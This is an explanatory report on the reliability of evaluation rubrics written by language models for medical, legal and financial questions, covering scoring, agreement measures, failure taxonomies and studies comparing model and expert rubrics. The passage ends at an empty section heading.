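# How reliable are evaluation rubrics written by language models, and what can expert audits of them guarantee in medicine, law and finance?

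## What is an evaluation rubric, and why do language models now write them?

An evaluation rubric is a list of requirements against which someone scores a written answer. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) traces the term to educational measurement, where a rubric turns a teacher's unspoken sense of quality into written standards that other markers can apply. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, took up rubrics because many of the answers they want to test have no single correct form. Advice about a lease, a drug or an acquisition can be good in several ways and bad in many more, so it cannot be checked against an answer key as a sum can.

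Each requirement in a rubric is a criterion, which an answer either meets or fails to meet. Each criterion has a weight, the number of points it adds to the score if the answer meets it. A penalty is a criterion with a negative weight, which takes points from an answer that contains something it should not. The grader is the person or, far more often now, the language model that decides whether the answer meets each criterion. A language model that writes the criteria is called the writer model. An expert rubric is one written by qualified professionals. Researchers often use expert rubrics as the reference for judging other rubrics, although experts make mistakes too.

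Two large public collections of expert rubrics, HealthBench and *PRBench*, recur throughout this subject. HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, contains 5,000 medical conversations, for which 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria, by Chen and colleagues' count. *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025) covers law and finance, and 182 professionals wrote its 19,356 criteria for 1,100 tasks. Its criteria have weights from −10 to +10. One penalty deducts points from a response that discusses Section 355 of the US Internal Revenue Code when it is irrelevant to the question. Penalties are common in medicine as well. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), a study of Google's AI-written medical search summaries, used 41,180 HealthBench criteria, of which 12,218 (about 30%) described content to avoid.

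### Scoring an answer

HealthBench's scoring rule, which Dhole (2026), in *RubricRAG*, also uses, is a single division:

score = (sum of the weights of all criteria met) ÷ (sum of all positive weights)

A user might ask how much paracetamol an adult can safely take in a day. A small rubric for that question, with two answers scored against it, could look like this.

| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
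|---|---|---|---|
| States that the maximum for a healthy adult is 4 g in 24 hours | +5 | met | met |
| Warns that people with liver disease may need a lower dose | +3 | not met | met |
| Explains when to seek medical help | +2 | met | not met |
| Score | 10 available | 7 ÷ 10 = 70% | 8 ÷ 10 = 80% |

The rubric could also include a penalty of −4 for telling the reader that a few tablets over the maximum do no harm. If Answer B contains that reassurance, its points fall from 8 to 4 and its score falls to 40%, well behind Answer A. The divisor stays at 10 because it excludes penalties. An answer that got nothing right and gave the false reassurance would score −40%. Akyürek and colleagues average such scores over all questions and clip the average to between 0 and 1.

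Other projects use different scoring rules. Shah, Hines and colleagues (2026), in *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation*, use only positive weights and let the grader give partial credit for a criterion. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, word their penalties positively, so an answer earns points if it "avoids misinformation". This wording increases the divisor and raises the score of an answer that merely does no harm. Percentage scores from different projects are therefore not comparable.

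A score can mislead because of the rubric, the grader or the choice of questions. If the paracetamol rubric contained an error, such as 6 g instead of 4 g, every correct answer would lose five points. Even with a correct rubric, a grader might fail to recognise "4,000 mg" as 4 g. And even if the rubric and the grader are both good, a hospital can learn little about doses for children from a test with questions only about healthy adults. This report is about errors in the rubric.

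Better graders do not remove those errors. Akyürek and colleagues told their experts to put into each criterion all the information that a grader needs to apply it. The rule is sensible because it lets a grader without legal or medical training check an answer, but it also means that the professional knowledge has to come from the rubric instead of the grader. A grader that follows instructions perfectly will therefore apply a mistaken 6 g limit as written.

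### Why graders use rubrics at all

The alternative is to show the grader an answer and ask for a mark out of 100. *FrontierFinance* (Krumdick, Reddy and colleagues, April 2026) compared the two approaches. (Another finance benchmark, by Zhang and colleagues, has the same name.) In each of its 25 tasks, an AI agent uses a computer to build a complete financial model, such as the spreadsheet behind a leveraged buyout. Finance professionals spent an average of more than 18 hours on each task they attempted. Human graders marked the results of 10 tasks, and the researchers then had Claude Sonnet 4.6, an Anthropic model, grade with and without the rubric.

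The correlation between the model's marks and the experts' was 0.204 without the rubric and 0.627 with it. A correlation of 1 means that two sets of marks rise and fall in exact proportion, and 0 means that they have no linear relation. The square of the correlation gives the share of the variation in the experts' marks that the model's marks accounted for, which was about 4% without the rubric and about 39% with it.

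The gain is large, but it comes from only ten tasks. A finance professional also wrote the rubric, while someone without financial expertise wrote the short marking guide that replaced it, so some of the improvement may come from the expertise rather than the format. Even with the rubric, the model consistently gave AI-built spreadsheets higher marks than the human graders did. The result supports rubrics written by people who know the subject, but it leaves open whether a model's rubric would have done as well.

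Studies in medicine have had similar results. Dhole gave several open-weight models pairs of answers to HealthBench questions and found that they picked the better answer more often with a rubric specific to the question than with general criteria or no rubric. However, the answers were easy to tell apart, because physicians wrote the good ones and a model produced the bad ones by following rubrics for unrelated questions. Gunjal and colleagues found that rubrics helped model graders of every size they tried, and helped the smallest most.

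### Why experts cannot write them all

The obvious limit on expert-written rubrics is the experts' time. Krumdick and colleagues needed about 27.5 hours to design and build the tasks for each of their five types of financial model. Shah and colleagues asked clinicians to write rubrics for notes that an AI system had drafted from medical consultations. They accepted a rubric only if it scored its author's favorite note above their least favorite in all three scoring runs. The project produced 5,797 rubrics, of which 3,060 passed and 1,646 went into the final benchmark of 823 cases. A rubric written by a model cost roughly a thousandth as much as one written by a clinician.

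Developers now use rubrics to train models as well as test them. They reward the model for answers that meet more criteria, and training requires far more questions than a benchmark does. Gunjal and colleagues assembled about 20,000 medical questions for training, each with a rubric of 7 to 20 criteria. That makes between 140,000 and 400,000 criteria, three to eight times as many as 262 physicians wrote for HealthBench.

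Expert rubrics can become outdated. Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026) point out in *FinAutoRubric* that each expert rubric in finance is tied to one cutoff date, after which new company filings and market events change which figures are correct. A criterion that gives a company's latest quarterly revenue can be out of date within three months, and moving a benchmark to a new date means repeating the expert work item by item. Institutions also differ in the evidence they permit and in what they regard as material, so one public rubric cannot serve them all. Lee and colleagues make this case only for finance, where it is strongest, since dosing guidance and statutes usually change more slowly than accounts.

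### How a model writes a rubric

Methods differ mainly in what the writer model receives besides its instructions. Some provide only the question. TICK, a 2024 system by Cook and colleagues, turns a user's request into a checklist this way. For medical questions, Dhole similarly prompts the model to act as a physician, write both positive and negative criteria, and attach whole-number points that roughly reflect clinical importance. Every medical fact in the resulting rubric comes from what the model retained from training, and no step checks those facts against a source.

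A language model can base a rubric on a reference answer. Gunjal and colleagues had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, write medical rubrics this way, and tested whether the reference answers helped. They trained a small model on rubric scores for about 3,500 HealthBench questions, then tested it on 1,000 others. The small model scored 35.9% when the model writing the rubrics had reference answers and 32.0% when it didn't. With rubrics written by physicians, it scored 34.8%. These scores are indirect evidence of rubric quality, because a model can improve even if some of the criteria it was trained on are false. Errors in a reference answer can also carry over into the rubric.

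Another approach shows the writer model a good and a bad answer to the same question and has it list what separates them. *OpenRubrics* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) built a large collection of rubrics this way. The same model then judged each pair of answers using the new rubric, and the rubric was kept only if the verdict matched the known preference. This filter removes rubrics that favour the worse answer, but it can miss a false criterion. Suppose the paracetamol rubric says 6 g, and both answers correctly say 4 g. The better answer still scores higher for its liver warning and advice about seeking help, so the rubric is kept.

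Retrieved documents can supply the facts more directly. In *GAPS* (2025), a benchmark for clinical AI, an automated pipeline derives each positive and negative criterion from authoritative medical guidelines. Dhole's RubricRAG instead retrieves expert rubrics for similar questions. These show the model what a physician's criteria look like, but they may not contain the fact at issue.

Experts can also write general guidance once and have the model apply it to each new question. Lee and colleagues' FinAutoRubric does this, combining the guidance with research and automated review. Developers increasingly mix these inputs. For example, the generator in *Rubricon* (2026) uses the task, example answers and any reference material that comes with the dataset.

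### Measures of agreement and uncertainty

Researchers usually test whether a model's rubric does the same job as an expert's by scoring the same answers with both and comparing the results. Kendall's tau measures how closely the two rankings agree. It is the number of pairs of answers that both rubrics put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. If the expert's rubric ranks three answers A, B, C from best to worst and the model's ranks them A, C, B, the rubrics agree on two pairs (A above B and A above C) and disagree on one (B and C), so tau is (2 − 1) ÷ 3, or 0.33. Tau ranges from 1 for identical rankings to −1 for reversed ones. Without ties, a tau of 0.4 means that the two rubrics order 70% of pairs the same way, when chance alone would give about 50%. A variant, tau-b, adjusts for tied scores.

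Tau does not reflect how high the scores are. If one rubric gives three answers 90%, 80% and 70% and another gives them 30%, 20% and 10%, tau is 1, even though the two rubrics would lead a hospital to opposite conclusions about whether to use the system. Lee and colleagues therefore also report the average gap between the two rubrics' scores, which is 60 percentage points in this example.

Cohen's kappa measures how much two graders agree on yes-or-no judgments, such as whether an answer meets a criterion, after correcting for chance. Suppose two graders judge the same 100 cases, each says "met" in 50 of them, and they agree in 80. Chance would produce agreement in about 50, so kappa is (80 − 50) ÷ (100 − 50), or 0.6. The correction matters most when one verdict dominates. If both graders say "met" 90% of the time, chance produces agreement in 82 cases out of 100, so graders who agree in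 82 have a kappa of zero.

On 101 PRBench tasks, Akyürek and colleagues measured an average kappa of 0.605 between GPT-4.1 and two experts, and 0.589 between the experts themselves. The model therefore agreed with the experts about as much as they agreed with each other when applying the criteria. The comparison does not test whether the criteria were right.

A confidence interval is the range of true values reasonably consistent with a sample. An expert might check 100 randomly chosen criteria and find 10 faulty, meaning wrong, contradictory, uncheckable or aimed at the wrong thing. The best estimate of the error rate is then 10%, and the 95% interval runs from about 5% to 18%. With 100 faulty criteria in a sample of 1,000, the estimate is the same but the interval narrows to about 8% to 12%. The 95% means that over many repeated samples, intervals calculated this way would contain the true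 rate at least about 95 times in 100.

Akyürek and colleagues ran each PRBench evaluation three times and reported 95% intervals around the average scores. These intervals reflect only how much scores vary between runs. A false criterion is the same in every run, so it can shift all three scores by the same amount without widening the interval.

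## In what ways can a rubric be wrong?

People who design exams and psychological tests judge them by their reliability and validity. Reliability is the extent to which an answer gets the same score when someone marks it again. Validity is the extent to which the score measures what it should, and even a perfectly reliable rubric can lack it.

A rubric can reward a false statement, and graders who apply it correctly will still agree with each other. Suppose a defendant convicted in a US federal court asks how long they have to appeal. The limit is normally 14 days from the entry of judgment, and a defendant who files later could lose the right to appeal. The rubric, however, awards 6 of its 10 points for saying that the limit is 30 days, which is the usual limit in civil cases, and 4 points for explaining where to file. Answer A says 14 days, Answer B says 30, and both explain where to file.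 Any careful grader will give A 40% and B 100%, and will give the same scores if asked to grade them again. Two such graders would have a kappa of 1, which means perfect agreement.

Having the same model write the rubric again may not reveal the error, because a model that has learned the wrong deadline could write it into every version. According to Chen and colleagues, GER-Eval, a 2026 study by Siro and colleagues, found that rubrics from one model are consistent with each other but differ considerably from those of other models.

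*Rubricon* instructs the model to test each criterion's validity before adding it, by trying to generate a plausible wrong answer that would pass and a plausible right answer that would fail. The 30-day criterion has both defects, since it passes Answer B, which is wrong, and fails Answer A, which is right. But detecting these defects requires the correct deadline, and a model that could supply it would probably not have written the criterion.

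### The nine failure modes of RIFT

*RIFT*, short for "RubrIc Failure mode Taxonomy" (Qi, Dickens and colleagues, 2026), lists nine ways a rubric can go wrong in its current version. Most of the researchers work at Snorkel AI, a company that produces data for training and testing models. The examples in this table apply the nine failure modes to medicine, law and finance.

| Failure mode | What is wrong | Example |
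|---|---|---|
| Subjective | The wording depends on the grader's taste | "Gives appropriate advice about chest pain" |
| Ungrounded | The grader must check a fact but has nothing to check it against | "States the company's 2025 revenue correctly", with no figure |
| Non-atomic | One pass-or-fail item contains several requirements | "Identifies the limitation period, the right court and the filing fee" |
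| Missing criteria | No criterion covers something the question requires | A rubric on taking ibuprofen in late pregnancy omits the risk to the baby |
| Misaligned | The criterion rewards the wrong thing or assumes something untrue | A tenant asks about eviction, and the criterion rewards advice for landlords |
| Rigid | The criterion is stricter than the question | "Uses a discounted cash flow model", when the user asked for any reasonable valuation |
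| Redundant | Two criteria score the same thing | "Advises calling an ambulance" and "Tells the user to phone for emergency help" |
| Hackable | An answer can earn top marks through superficial features | "Cites at least five cases", whether or not they are relevant |
| Miscalibrated weights | Minor points outweigh the main one | 8 points for a neat table and 1 for the correct tax bill |

Subjective, ungrounded and non-atomic criteria make a rubric unreliable because graders can interpret them differently. For example, if a single criterion asks for the limitation period, the court and the fee, one grader may pass an answer that omits the fee and another may fail it. Qi and colleagues treat the other six modes as failures of content validity, meaning that the criteria do not properly represent what the question calls for.

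Some of these errors are easy to confuse. A rubric that mentions a requirement vaguely is subjective, while one that never mentions it has a missing criterion. To check whether one of two criteria is redundant, an annotator imagines deleting it. It is redundant if the rubric would still test the same things and only the points would change. Two criteria can depend on each other without being redundant, for example when one requires an answer to name the correct court and the other requires it to explain that court's procedure.

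An annotator should also label a criterion ungrounded if it requires a calculated figure but sets no tolerance for how far off the answer can be. An analyst who compared rubrics for Lee and colleagues noted that the expert rubrics in two finance benchmarks often lacked tolerances. Without one, a grader has to decide whether a profit margin of 12.3% matches an expected 12.34%.

The usual fix for an ungrounded criterion is to write the answer into it, as PRBench's experts had to do. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) gives "Mentions the capital city of Canada" as a bad criterion and "Mentions the capital city of Canada is Ottawa" as a good one. A criterion that wrongly named Toronto would also pass RIFT's test for grounding, which requires only that the grader has something to check against.

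### How the researchers built the list

Three experts developed the taxonomy from 85 rubrics, some written by people and others generated by models. They first wrote open-ended criticisms of the rubrics. GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, proposed categories based on these criticisms, and the experts revised the categories over four rounds, until they found no new kinds of failure in new rubrics. The rubrics came from datasets covering instruction following, coding, creative writing and research reports. None of the datasets was specifically medical, legal or financial, so the taxonomy could miss faults particular to those fields. In *Are We Grading Properly?*, Dixit and Hosseini (2026) have since applied the taxonomy to three medical benchmarks.

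An earlier version of the RIFT paper listed eight failure modes. It combined "misaligned" and "rigid" into one mode and had none for weights. It also included "low signal", for rubrics that give almost the same score to answers of very different quality. Three annotators tested that version and agreed on 87% of labels on average, with a kappa of 0.64. They agreed least often, 80% of the time, on the combined mode.

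The earlier version also compared human-written rubrics with model-written ones. Annotators judged 63% of the human-written rubrics misaligned or rigid, compared with 20% of the model-written ones. Subjective wording was more common in the model-written rubrics (87% compared with 53%). These percentages fit samples of only 19 human-written and 30 model-written rubrics, and the two groups came from different datasets, so the differences may partly reflect the tasks. The results are still a reason not to assume that an expert's rubric is sound.

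### Factual errors

RIFT has no separate mode for a criterion that states something false. The closest is "misaligned", which covers incorrect assumptions. However, an expert checking a medical or legal rubric needs finer distinctions because different errors require different checks.

The simplest error is a wrong value, such as the 6 g limit for paracetamol. A pharmacist can check that quickly, but other claims are disputed. *JHealthBench-L* (2026), an adaptation of HealthBench for Japan, describes a rubric on leg cramps that awarded 5 points for listing low calcium, magnesium or potassium among the causes and deducted 7 for recommending cold application. The clinicians reviewing it questioned the evidence for both criteria, but the researchers kept them and attached notes. Two auditors could reasonably disagree about whether to count these criteria as errors.

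Criteria become outdated in medicine and law as well as in finance. Until 2024, the US Preventive Services Task Force recommended routine mammograms from the age of 50 and left earlier screening to individual choice. It now recommends them from 40, so a criterion based on the old guideline penalises an answer that follows the new one. Statutes change too. The US federal estate tax exemption was $13.99 million for people who died in 2025 and is $15 million for deaths in 2026. A model that learned mostly from older documents is liable to write outdated criteria, and a reviewer relying on memory may miss them.

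Other criteria are wrong because they state the law of another jurisdiction. The time limit for suing over a breach of contract is generally six years in England and five in Scotland. If a rubric says six years for a Scottish contract, a search will turn up plenty of support for the wrong figure. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) recommends recording the jurisdiction, date and forum for each generated legal answer under evaluation. The same details would help an auditor, who otherwise has to guess which law a criterion should reflect.

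In finance, a criterion can be factually correct and still be faulty. Suppose a question asks for an analysis of a company using information available on 31 March, and the rubric requires a correct revenue figure that the company published on 25 April. No answer that respects the cutoff can contain that figure. An auditor who checks the figure against the company's accounts will miss the fault unless they also check the publication date.

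An invented source is particularly damaging. If a criterion requires an answer to cite a court case that does not exist, only an answer that invents the same case can earn the points. Following the rubric won't reveal the error to a grader. The auditor has to look up the case and read it, since even a real case may not support the stated rule.

Experts make factual errors too. Lee and colleagues found an error in the expert rubric for 3 of the 45 finance questions they examined (about 7%). In medicine, *Position* (2026), a paper arguing that medical AI neglects real treatment outcomes, compares the 1,135 physician-written criteria in HealthBench Professional with clinical guidelines. It excludes 150 criteria about matters such as formatting. Of the 985 clinical criteria that remain, it classifies 881 as supported by a passage in a guideline, 67 as absent from the guideline, 28 as contradicted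 by it, and 9 as concerning questions on which the guideline acknowledges a lack of evidence or consensus.

The 28 contradictions are just under 3% of the clinical criteria. However, a Google model, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, classified the criteria. The researchers checked its classifications by hand and allowed for an error rate of up to 3%, so the model's mistakes could account for many of the 28. The 67 criteria absent from the guidelines are not necessarily wrong either, since guidelines omit much that competent doctors know.

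### Inconsistencies

A rubric can also contradict itself. *JHealthBench-L* gives an example from HealthBench in which a 50-year-old with no family history of cancer asks what screenings to have. Two criteria worth 7 points each reward listing screenings for other conditions, such as diabetes and hearing loss, and giving general lifestyle advice. Four other criteria penalise straying from the question, so an answer can gain and lose points for the same content. Reviewers flagged 67 items in the Japanese adaptation, and roughly a third of these originated in HealthBench's own criteria. The faults included contradictions, duplicates, unfinished text and criteria with the wrong sign, which reward what they should penalise or the reverse.

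RIFT does not list contradiction among its nine modes, although its annotation instructions call for a "Self-Contradictory" label where one applies. *PReMISE* (2026), a study of rubrics for model graders, includes contradiction as one of five pass-or-fail tests of how well a rubric is constructed. Three models vote on whether the rubric contains contradictory rules.

A reference answer allows a more direct test of whether criteria are compatible. The instructions for writing rubrics in *Direct Reasoning Optimization* (2025) require the reference answer to satisfy every criterion at once. If one answer meets all the positive criteria and incurs no penalty, the criteria must be compatible. They may still be false, since a reference answer with the 30-day deadline would fully satisfy the faulty appeal rubric.

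A rubric is also inconsistent if it penalizes an answer twice for one mistake. Suppose a finance rubric awards 4 points for a company's operating profit and 4 for its operating margin, which is the profit divided by revenue. Revenue is $300 million and profit is $90 million, so the margin is 30%. If an answer gives the profit as $80 million but divides correctly, it gets a margin of 26.7% and loses all 8 points for one mistake. The two criteria would not necessarily count as redundant under RIFT, because reading an account and calculating a margin are different skills. The fault is that the rubric has no rule giving credit for a correct calculation based on an earlier wrong figure. Teachers often give this credit, but the analyst working with Lee and colleagues noted that the expert rubrics did not.

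Rubrics can also be inconsistent with one another. If two patients ask nearly the same question about chest pain, one rubric might require advice to call an ambulance while the other accepts advice to see a doctor that week. Each could look reasonable to an expert who saw it alone. *GAPS* argues that HealthBench may score different questions against divergent, subjective standards. For *LexRubric* (2026), a legal benchmark, experts tried to prevent this problem by agreeing on common standards before writing any rubrics. The standards specify, for example, what an answer should do when the law depends on the jurisdiction or when the user has left out an important fact. The experts also had a rule against assessing the same legal point more than once in a rubric.

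Finally, a rubric may not specify which criterion matters more. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) examines cases in which a model grader agrees with a human about the better answer even though the rubric does not determine which one is better. Suppose Answer A scores 0.9 for accuracy and 0.5 for completeness, and Answer B scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the two qualities count equally, B wins 0.75 to 0.70. If accuracy counts for 60%, A wins 0.74 to 0.72. A rubric that states only that both qualities matter supports either verdict, so the grader has to decide how to weigh them. In a test with explicit rules, the study required graders to choose a winner only if one answer was at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. If the criteria conflicted, the graders had to withhold judgment.

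### Weights and essential criteria

Numerical weights settle such conflicts, but the weights themselves can be wrong. Qi and colleagues measure this with "failure score retention", the share of the points that an answer can keep after failing a core requirement and meeting all the others:

failure score retention = (total weight − weight of the failed core requirement) ÷ total weight

In the paper's example, a memo must recommend whether to freeze a project for external review. One rubric awards 5 points for the correct recommendation, 3 for reporting a measurement and 1 for the right filename. A memo with the wrong recommendation can still get 4 of 9 points, so retention, the share of points it can keep, is 44%. Another rubric awards 5 points each for the filename, the measurement and clear headings, but only 1 for the recommendation. A memo with the wrong recommendation can then get 15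 of 16 points, or 94%. Even if every criterion in the second rubric were true, clear and relevant, the score would be almost useless to someone who needed the right decision.

The formula depends on knowing which requirements are core. For this, Qi and colleagues use the content validity ratio, which the American industrial psychologist Charles Lawshe proposed in 1975 as a way to choose questions for employment tests. Each member of an expert panel says whether an item is essential. If N is the size of the panel and n is the number who say yes, then:

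content validity ratio = (n − N/2) ÷ (N/2)

With five experts, the ratio is 1 if all of them consider the item essential, 0.6 if four do, 0.2 if three do and −1 if none do. Qi and colleagues treat a criterion as core if its ratio is above zero, which takes three of the five votes. This is a low threshold, since five people voting by coin toss would reach it half the time. Under Lawshe's own table of minimum values, a panel of five had to be unanimous.

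Using such panels, Qi and colleagues found that 10 of 48 expert rubrics weighted their criteria backwards, giving more weight to what the panel considered less essential. Each panel consisted of five personas that GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, simulated from one-line profiles. For a task about reviewing ambulance records of heart attacks, the profiles included an emergency medical director, a cardiologist and a documentation auditor. The finding is therefore a disagreement between human experts and a model imitating experts. The humans may have been wrong in some of the ten cases, but five personas from the same model can share its errors, so their votes are weaker evidence than those of five independent professionals.

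### Testing whether a model can identify the faults

Qi and colleagues also damaged rubrics deliberately to see whether the faults could be told apart. They started with 60 expert rubrics for tasks from GDPval, a benchmark of professional work, and Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of computing tasks. For every failure mode except miscalibrated weights, they made a version of each rubric with about half its criteria changed, which produced 480 damaged rubrics. Another 240, for a total of 720, helped show how the effects varied with the amount of damage. A model did most of the rewriting. For example, it removed the expected figures to make criteria ungrounded, or replaced a substantive requirement with a count of keywords to make them hackable. The study did not include contradictions as a type of damage, or isolate false values in otherwise sound criteria.

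The researchers then compared two ways of identifying the damage. One was a classifier, a program that used measurements such as the average content validity ratio, the number of criteria and their relevance to the task. It identified the correct fault 75.0% of the time. The other was to ask a frontier model what was wrong with the rubric, and its answer was correct 56.7% of the time. The frontier model recognised only 18% of healthy rubrics as healthy and identified none of the 60 ungrounded rubrics, while the classifier identified 78% of the ungrounded ones.

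The comparison favours the classifier because only the classifier had measurements of how each damaged rubric differed from the original. Deleting half of a rubric's criteria removed 7.3 criteria on average, which is easy to detect by comparing the rubric with the original. A hospital that receives a new rubric with seven criteria has no original, so it cannot tell from the number alone whether another seven are missing.

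The 18% figure also needs careful interpretation because the researchers counted the original expert rubrics as healthy, although their own analysis suggested that some had badly chosen weights. Some of the frontier model's apparent false alarms may therefore have been real faults. Even so, a reviewer that objects to more than four in five expert rubrics would leave people with a lot to recheck.

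The measurements were most informative for hackable, rigid and misaligned criteria. Making criteria hackable lowered the average content validity ratio by 2.83 standard deviations when GPT-5.5 rated them, and by 2.51 when a panel of three models from Anthropic and Google rated them. The result therefore does not depend on using one particular model as the rater, although no human experts took part in that check. The ratio also fell further as the researchers damaged more criteria, so it gave some indication of how serious the problem was.

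Ungrounded criteria barely affected the measurements, however many there were. A criterion that requires "the correct dose" without stating it seems as relevant and essential as one that gives the dose. Merging criteria made a rubric look better, because the combined items seemed more relevant on average than the separate ones. Anyone who judges rubrics by average relevance could therefore reward a writer model for merging criteria.

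## How often do model-written rubrics differ from experts' rubrics or state something false?

Most research on this question compares a model's rubric with an expert's, but the two can differ without either being wrong. A pharmacist's rubric for the paracetamol question might cover the 4 g limit, the risk to people with liver disease and when to seek help. A model's rubric might leave out liver disease and instead mention that many cold remedies also contain paracetamol. Everything in both rubrics is true, and they could rank a set of answers in the same order if the answers that mention liver disease are mostly the ones that mention cold remedies.

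A false criterion, however, can closely match the wording of an expert's. If the pharmacist writes "States that the maximum for a healthy adult is 4 g in 24 hours" and the model writes the same sentence with 6 g, 13 of the 14 words are identical. A program that compares wording would count the two as a good match. A study can therefore find large differences between rubrics without finding any false criteria, or find close agreement and miss several false ones.

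### Criteria that the experts did not write

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *RubricBench*, collected 1,147 pairs of answers for which people had already recorded a preference. Two annotators independently wrote a rubric for each question without seeing the answers, and a senior reviewer merged the two versions, keeping only the criteria both annotators agreed on. Most of the merged rubrics had four to six criteria. The researchers compared them with rubrics generated by five published methods. The best method reproduced 53.8% of the human criteria and the worst 26.3%. Depending on the method, between 54% and 76% of the generated criteria matched nothing in the human rubric.

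Zhang and colleagues call this unmatched share the "hallucination rate", but it does not measure whether a criterion is false. It also depends heavily on rubric length. The OpenRubrics method averaged 15.4 criteria per question and had a rate of 72.6%. A 15-item rubric with one match for each of five human criteria would have a rate of 67%, even though it covered everything the annotators wanted. Length explains only part of the OpenRubrics rate, however, because its rubrics covered less than half of the human criteria.

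Many of the extra criteria seem reasonable but minor. On a five-point scale of how necessary each criterion was to the user's request, 17.9% of 732 model-written criteria got the lowest rating, compared with 10.1% of 574 human-written ones. The models' criteria were also more often extremely strict (12.8% compared with 7.7%). These differences are much smaller than a hallucination rate of 70% suggests. *DoGBench* (2026), a benchmark for software documentation, similarly found that generated rubrics tended to be longer than the software maintainers' own, and that many of the additional criteria identified valid improvements that the maintainers might consider less important.

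In medicine, Dhole compared physicians' HealthBench rubrics with those of Qwen3-14B, a small open-weight model. He scored the similarity of criteria from 0 to 1 and counted a criterion as unmatched if nothing in the other rubric reached a chosen threshold. At a threshold of 0.2, 55.7% of the criteria that the model wrote from the question alone were unmatched, as were 56.4% of the physicians' criteria. At a threshold of 0.1, the model's unmatched share fell to 8.7%. This share reflects the choice of threshold as much as the model's behaviour, so it isn't a reliable measure of how often models invent medical criteria.

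Giving the model physicians' rubrics for similar questions reduced both shares to between 41% and 42% at the 0.2 threshold. It also made the rubrics more repetitive, as the proportion of pairs of criteria that overlapped rose from 12.6% to 17.0%.

In one of Dhole's examples, the model's rubric penalises good behaviour, which is a more serious fault than any mismatch. A woman in labour at a rural health post with no surgery unit asks what to do if there are complications. Five of the model's ten criteria have negative weights, and all five describe good behaviour. One deducts 5 points from an answer that "avoids suggesting any home management of complications without professional care". The positive weights add up to 17 and the negative weights to −17, so an answer that met every criterion would score 0%. When the model was shown physicians' rubrics for similar questions, only one of its five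 penalties had this fault, and an ideal answer would get 47 of 57 points, or 82%.

The physicians' rubric for this question is flawed too, because it awards 7 points for saying that light pressure may help a prolonged labour but deducts 10 for recommending light abdominal pressure to stimulate contractions. A model-written rubric that left out both criteria would be counted as missing two expert criteria, though it would arguably be the better rubric.

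### Whether the rubrics lead to the same verdicts

Dhole scored physician-written answers to 300 HealthBench questions with both sets of rubrics. The average score was 36.6% with the physicians' rubrics and −3.5% with the rubrics that the model wrote from the question alone. Penalties with the wrong sign, like those in the labour example, probably explain part of this gap.

Showing the model 20 expert rubrics for randomly chosen questions before it wrote its own brought the average score from its rubrics to 39.7%, close to the physicians' figure. However, the rank correlation between the two sets of scores rose only from 0.43 to 0.47, so the rubrics still often differed on which questions the physicians had answered well. Using rubrics for similar questions as examples raised the correlation to 0.55 at best. Larger models might do better, since Dhole tested only one writer model, which was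 small by 2026 standards.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether seven models, including GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek-v3.2, could pick the answer that people preferred. Each model tried with no rubric, then with a rubric it had written itself, then with the human rubric. The models chose correctly 46.7% to 60.4% of the time with their own rubrics, when guessing would give 50%, and 73.4% to 85.3% with the human rubrics. The gap ranged from 22 to 28 percentage points and averaged about 26.

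The researchers chose those pairs to be unusually difficult. In each, the worse answer was much longer, better formatted or more confident, or a correct conclusion could hide faulty reasoning. This explains why DeepSeek-v3.2 scored 38.8% without a rubric, worse than a coin toss. The 26-point gap therefore applies to misleading pairs like these, and could be much smaller for ordinary answers. The pairs came from general chat, coding, science, instruction following and safety, not professional work in medicine, law or finance.

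The human rubrics often did better because they tested something more important. One user asked what savings "120000 for 30 year" would produce, but gave no interest rate. The human rubric required an answer to identify the missing rate and ask for it. The model's rubric checked the calculation, so it favoured an answer that assumed 3% over one that asked. This made the model's rubric misaligned, in the terms of the RIFT taxonomy, although it stated nothing false.

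The gap was widest on safety questions, where the right answer may be to refuse. With the OpenRubrics method, Gemini 3 Flash chose correctly in 25.3% of these pairs when using its own rubrics and in 91.3% when using human ones. Only about 80 of the 1,147 pairs concerned safety, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the lower accuracy with model-written rubrics is worrying for medicine, where an answer may need to withhold advice until a doctor has seen the patient.

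Generating more criteria did not help. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 48.0% to 46.8% when the researchers sampled 32 rubrics instead of 4. Gemini 3 Flash reached 75.4% with just two randomly chosen human criteria, well above what any of the seven models achieved with its own rubrics. However, human rubrics have an advantage in this test because people also supplied the preferences that counted as correct. A rubric and a preference can agree because both reflect the same human habits, and a layperson's preference between two medical answers may be wrong.

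Models can also agree less when they use model-written criteria to grade specialist texts. In *Learning to Judge*, the paper that introduced GER-Eval, Siro, Aliannejadi and Aliannejadi (2026) had five models write general criteria, such as "coherence" and "accuracy", for four collections of texts, then tested whether other models gave similar scores using the same criteria. They measured agreement by the intraclass correlation, which is 1 if all graders give each text the same score and around 0 if they agree no better than chance. With criteria written by Meta's Llama, the correlation was between 0.73 and 0.81 for conversations, but between −0.02 and 0.19 for summaries of biomedical papers.

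In GER-Eval, the criteria for conversations transferred well between models, so Chen and colleagues go too far in concluding from it that it is a mistake to generate a rubric once and use it with every model. When the same five models used criteria written by people, their scores for biomedical summaries still had correlations of only −0.09 to 0.30 with human scores, compared with 0.77 to 0.82 for conversations. The biomedical result therefore does not show that the models had written bad criteria. A criterion that requires only "accuracy" leaves out the facts needed to judge it, whoever wrote it. Criteria this general can hardly be false, and Siro and colleagues did not independently check any facts, so their results are mainly evidence about what happens when a rubric omits the facts.

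A model's rubric can also produce scores close to an expert's while using quite different criteria. Hong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Write Reliable Rubrics?*, studied rubrics for AI agents that try to reproduce published experiments. They had two models write rubrics in four settings, some with additional help, and compared these rubrics with reference rubrics. In the best setting, agreement between scores approached a human baseline, but the criteria became only modestly more similar. The generated rubrics were often too fine-grained and tended to give high scores. Dhole's model erred toward low scores when it had only the question, so no single correction to the scores would fix both.

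### Canvas Medical's evidence in favour of model-written rubrics

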